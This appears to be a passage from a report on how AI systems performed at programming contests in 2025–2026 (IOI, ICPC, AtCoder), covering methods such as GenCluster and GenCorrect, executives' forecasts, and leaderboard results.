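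OpenAI used several general reasoning models and trained none of them for this contest. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said the best of them was the one that had just reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI used that model unchanged at the IOI. The only code OpenAI added around the models chose which programs to submit and connected the system to the judge. It chose programs using another model and a simple rule, instead of o1-ioi's elaborate strategy.

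The result supports Minaiev and colleagues' argument for general training over techniques built for one kind of contest. Brown went further and suggested that within a year the model alone might do better than with any selection code the team could write.

But OpenAI published much less about this entry than about o1-ioi. It did not release details of the models or the selection procedure, or say how much computing power it used. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the models got the answer right. They would usually have been right if a simple rule was enough to choose among a few dozen programs, but might have been right only occasionally if the rule had many thousands to choose from.

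### The same problems with an open-weight model

In October 2025, two months after OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia's researchers reported that GenCluster had reached gold level on the same problems with gpt-oss-120b. It scored 446.75 points, about eight above the gold threshold.

GenCluster works much like o1-ioi, by sampling, clustering and ranking. The model wrote 5,000 programs for each of 39 subtasks, or 195,000 in all, and the system sorted them into clusters using 100 generated inputs per subtask. The main difference is in the ranking. OpenAI had trained a scoring function to judge o1-ioi's programs, while GenCluster used the same general model to write and judge the programs. The model judged them in a tournament, where one program from each cluster had about ten matches against programs from randomly chosen clusters.

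Mass sampling took a lot of computation. The model generated about 7.3 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) to produce the programs, and as many again for the tournament. The system scored 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask and 114 points more with 5,000. The researchers also tried three other open-weight models, and none would have reached gold with 5,000 programs per subtask, even if it could have submitted every one.

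The system still lost points when selecting which programs to submit. On 35 of the 39 subtasks, the ranking placed a program with the best available score among its top 50 clusters, but a problem's 50 submissions have to cover all of its subtasks, of which there can be as many as 12. The gap between the system's score and what it could have scored without a submission limit grew as it sampled more programs.

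GenCluster's score is weaker evidence of ability than OpenAI's. The researchers worked after the contest and had access to the official tests, and the 446.75 points came from a single run that cleared the gold threshold by fewer points than most subtasks are worth. The model, gpt-oss-120b, is unlikely to have seen the problems in training, since OpenAI released it within days of the contest. Other people can check GenCluster's result, unlike OpenAI's, because the researchers described each step and used a public model.

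### Two forecasts from OpenAI's executives

On 3 February 2025, the date on which Metaculus later settled its question about IOI gold, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to students in Tokyo, according to the University of Tokyo's *UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students* (2025). According to quotations from the talk in an online post, *We're doing this new project called Stargate which has about 100 times*, Altman said that o3 was the 175th best competitive programmer in the world, that an internal model was by then around 50th, and that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

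Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made a similar forecast on a podcast shortly before o3's release that April. He thought this was the year when, "at least by the competitive coding benchmark, AI becomes better", as quoted in Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil*.

Neither forecast named a contest. Altman's figure for o3 fits the Codeforces rating that OpenAI had estimated from past problems, and the internal model's rank presumably came from a similar estimate. If so, only OpenAI could say whether a model reached first place on that measure. Live contests against strong human programmers are a better way to judge both forecasts:

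| Contest | OpenAI's system | Best human result |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | Second | First |
| IOI, summer 2025 | 533.29 points, behind five contestants | 591.23 points |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2026 | First | Second |
| AtCoder algorithm final, July 2026 | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |

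AtCoder is a Japanese contest site that invites some of the world's best programmers to its yearly finals in Tokyo. In the heuristic division, finalists write programs for a task that has no perfect answer, such as packing or routing, and compete for the highest score. In the algorithm division, they solve problems with exact answers, as at the IOI.

In the 2025 heuristic final, OpenAI's model led for most of the ten hours before Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it. The model finished ahead of the other 11 human finalists. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

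The best support for the two forecasts came that September at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university teams. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, and no human team solved more than 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* describes how the system submitted its programs to an official ICPC judge, who assessed them alongside the teams' entries.

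The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected OpenAI's statements about the set-up. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The system could run its code but had no internet access. Its first submission was correct on 11 problems, all of which GPT-5 had solved. The experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission.

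Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also took part remotely and solved 10 problems. Google DeepMind (2025) calculated that this would have placed it second among the university teams.

By the end of 2025, an AI had beaten every human team at the ICPC, one of the most important programming contests in the world. If Altman or Weil meant a result like this, it is fair to say the forecast came true. On the more natural reading, that AI would be better than any human competitor, the forecasts were wrong about 2025. In the same summer, OpenAI's systems lost to one adult professional at AtCoder and to five school students at the IOI. The ICPC also excludes the many top programmers who have left university, and its teams of three students share one computer, while an AI system can work on all 12 problems at once.

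They were right by July 2026. At that year's AtCoder finals, the organisers chose a heuristic problem that they expected to suit humans, and OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

The next day's algorithm final was an exhibition match between OpenAI's system and 12 human finalists, at an event that OpenAI sponsored. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system solved three of the five problems quickly, but after two hours had made several failed attempts at the other two, which observers considered unusually hard even for AtCoder. It solved one after about three hours and the other later in the seven-hour contest. Two of the five problems were not solved by any human. AtCoder had offered 600,000 yen to anyone who finished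 first and beat the AI, but instead it gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

Borys Minaiev, the former ICPC world champion who had worked on the o3 paper, said during the contest that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small amount of code that let it use more computing power. He said that six months earlier OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of these problems. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI already had a model at the end of 2025 that could beat the best humans at everything but had not entered it in the right contest.

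Altman had given the goal about 11 months, and the clear wins over the world's best took about 17. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found a similar pattern across 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly the exception, being slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18, which would turn Altman's 11 months into 11 to 33.

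### IOI 2026

The 2026 contest took place in Tashkent from 9 to 15 August, with nearly 400 contestants. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points (People's Daily, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). An Nvidia system that worked on the same problems during the contest scored 535.4.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's system as the first AI to beat the best human on a set of IOI problems. The system ran before the problems became public and used the contest's submission platform, with the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. But it was not an official contestant, and nobody from the IOI supervised the run, so we have to rely on Nvidia's account that it kept to the rules.

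The researchers further trained Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large Nvidia model, on worked solutions that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, had written for programming problems. They then used a method they call GenCorrect, which makes much better use of the judge's feedback than o1-ioi or GenCluster did.

In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote up to 200 programs for the whole problem, and the system submitted ten that differed from one another as much as possible. The judge returned a score for each subtask. The next round's prompt included these scores and three of the earlier programs. In the delivery example, the first ten submissions might solve small networks and single roads but not large branching networks. The next prompt would then include the programs that had earned those points, and the model could concentrate on large branching networks. In the fifth and last round, the model wrote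 1,000 programs, and the system ran them on generated tests to pick the final ten.

This comes to at most 10,800 programs for six problems, about an eighteenth of GenCluster's number. The system still needed up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at once. To fit the work into five hours, the researchers compressed the model. This made it 3.7 times as fast, but its average score on the 2025 problems with a single program per problem fell from 59.4 to 52.8 percent. They judged that more attempts and rounds of correction would help more than a better first attempt.

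It is unclear whether the special preparations for the contest helped. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran their standard method five times on the same problems, without the larger last round. The runs averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score lies inside that range, so luck could explain its advantage over the average. At least one run fell just short of Xu's 498.27, so the win over the best human was likely but not certain.

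Whether AI has passed the best human at the IOI also depends partly on which year's problems are used. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of Nvidia's system averaged 502, 89 points behind Hengxi Liu's winning score and also behind OpenAI's 2025 entry. The 2026 problems were harder for the students: the gold threshold fell from 438.30 to 361.12, and the winning score fell by 93 points. Nvidia's system handled them much better than the students did.

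Ficek and colleagues also tested what each stage of training contributes, using a much smaller model that has 30 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion of them at a time. These are its scores on the 2025 problems:

| Stage | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Original model, one program per problem | 130 |
| After training on worked solutions | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 291 |
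| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 |

For this small model, Saengja was right that worked solutions are an easier route than reinforcement learning. Training on them added 150 points, and reinforcement learning afterwards added only 11 more. Reinforcement learning alone added only about 19 points in 30 training steps. But the worked solutions came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far stronger model. Copying from a strong model is an easy way to catch up with it, but the strong model has to be trained first.

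The last row also shows how much this kind of model still depended on the system around it. Repeated correction raised the score by 177 points, from well below the gold threshold to above it.

### Full marks without the judge's help

By the autumn of 2026, the best general models no longer needed such a system. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, updated its IOI leaderboard on 29 October. It shows Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra with full marks on 18 problems, including those from the 2026 contest.

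Each model worked on an isolated computer with the materials a contestant receives, including the problem statement and sample tests. It could write and run any amount of code, without internet access, but had to decide for itself when its program was good enough. Vals AI scored only the final program, so one undetected bug could lose most of a problem's points.

Brown's guess that the model would soon do better without hand-built selection code proved right for these two models. Both got full marks, which no selection strategy can improve on. They did use OpenCode, a general coding tool that lets a model edit files and run programs, but it wasn't designed for the IOI.

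Models may have seen the older problems in training. Vals AI included several years partly to check for this, and says the 2026 problems came out after the tested models were trained. Both leading models got full marks on the 2026 set as well, on which the best human lost more than 100 points. The models were tested after the contest, but they submitted only one program per problem and got no feedback, which left little room for luck.

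GPT-6.1 Sol came third with 96.89 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 fourth with 95.06, but half of the 46 models on the leaderboard scored below 54 percent.

The two leaders were also cheap to run. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 24 minutes and $5.31 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 32 minutes and $6.50. At those rates, a full IOI of six problems would cost less than $40 with either model and take about three hours, while students get ten.
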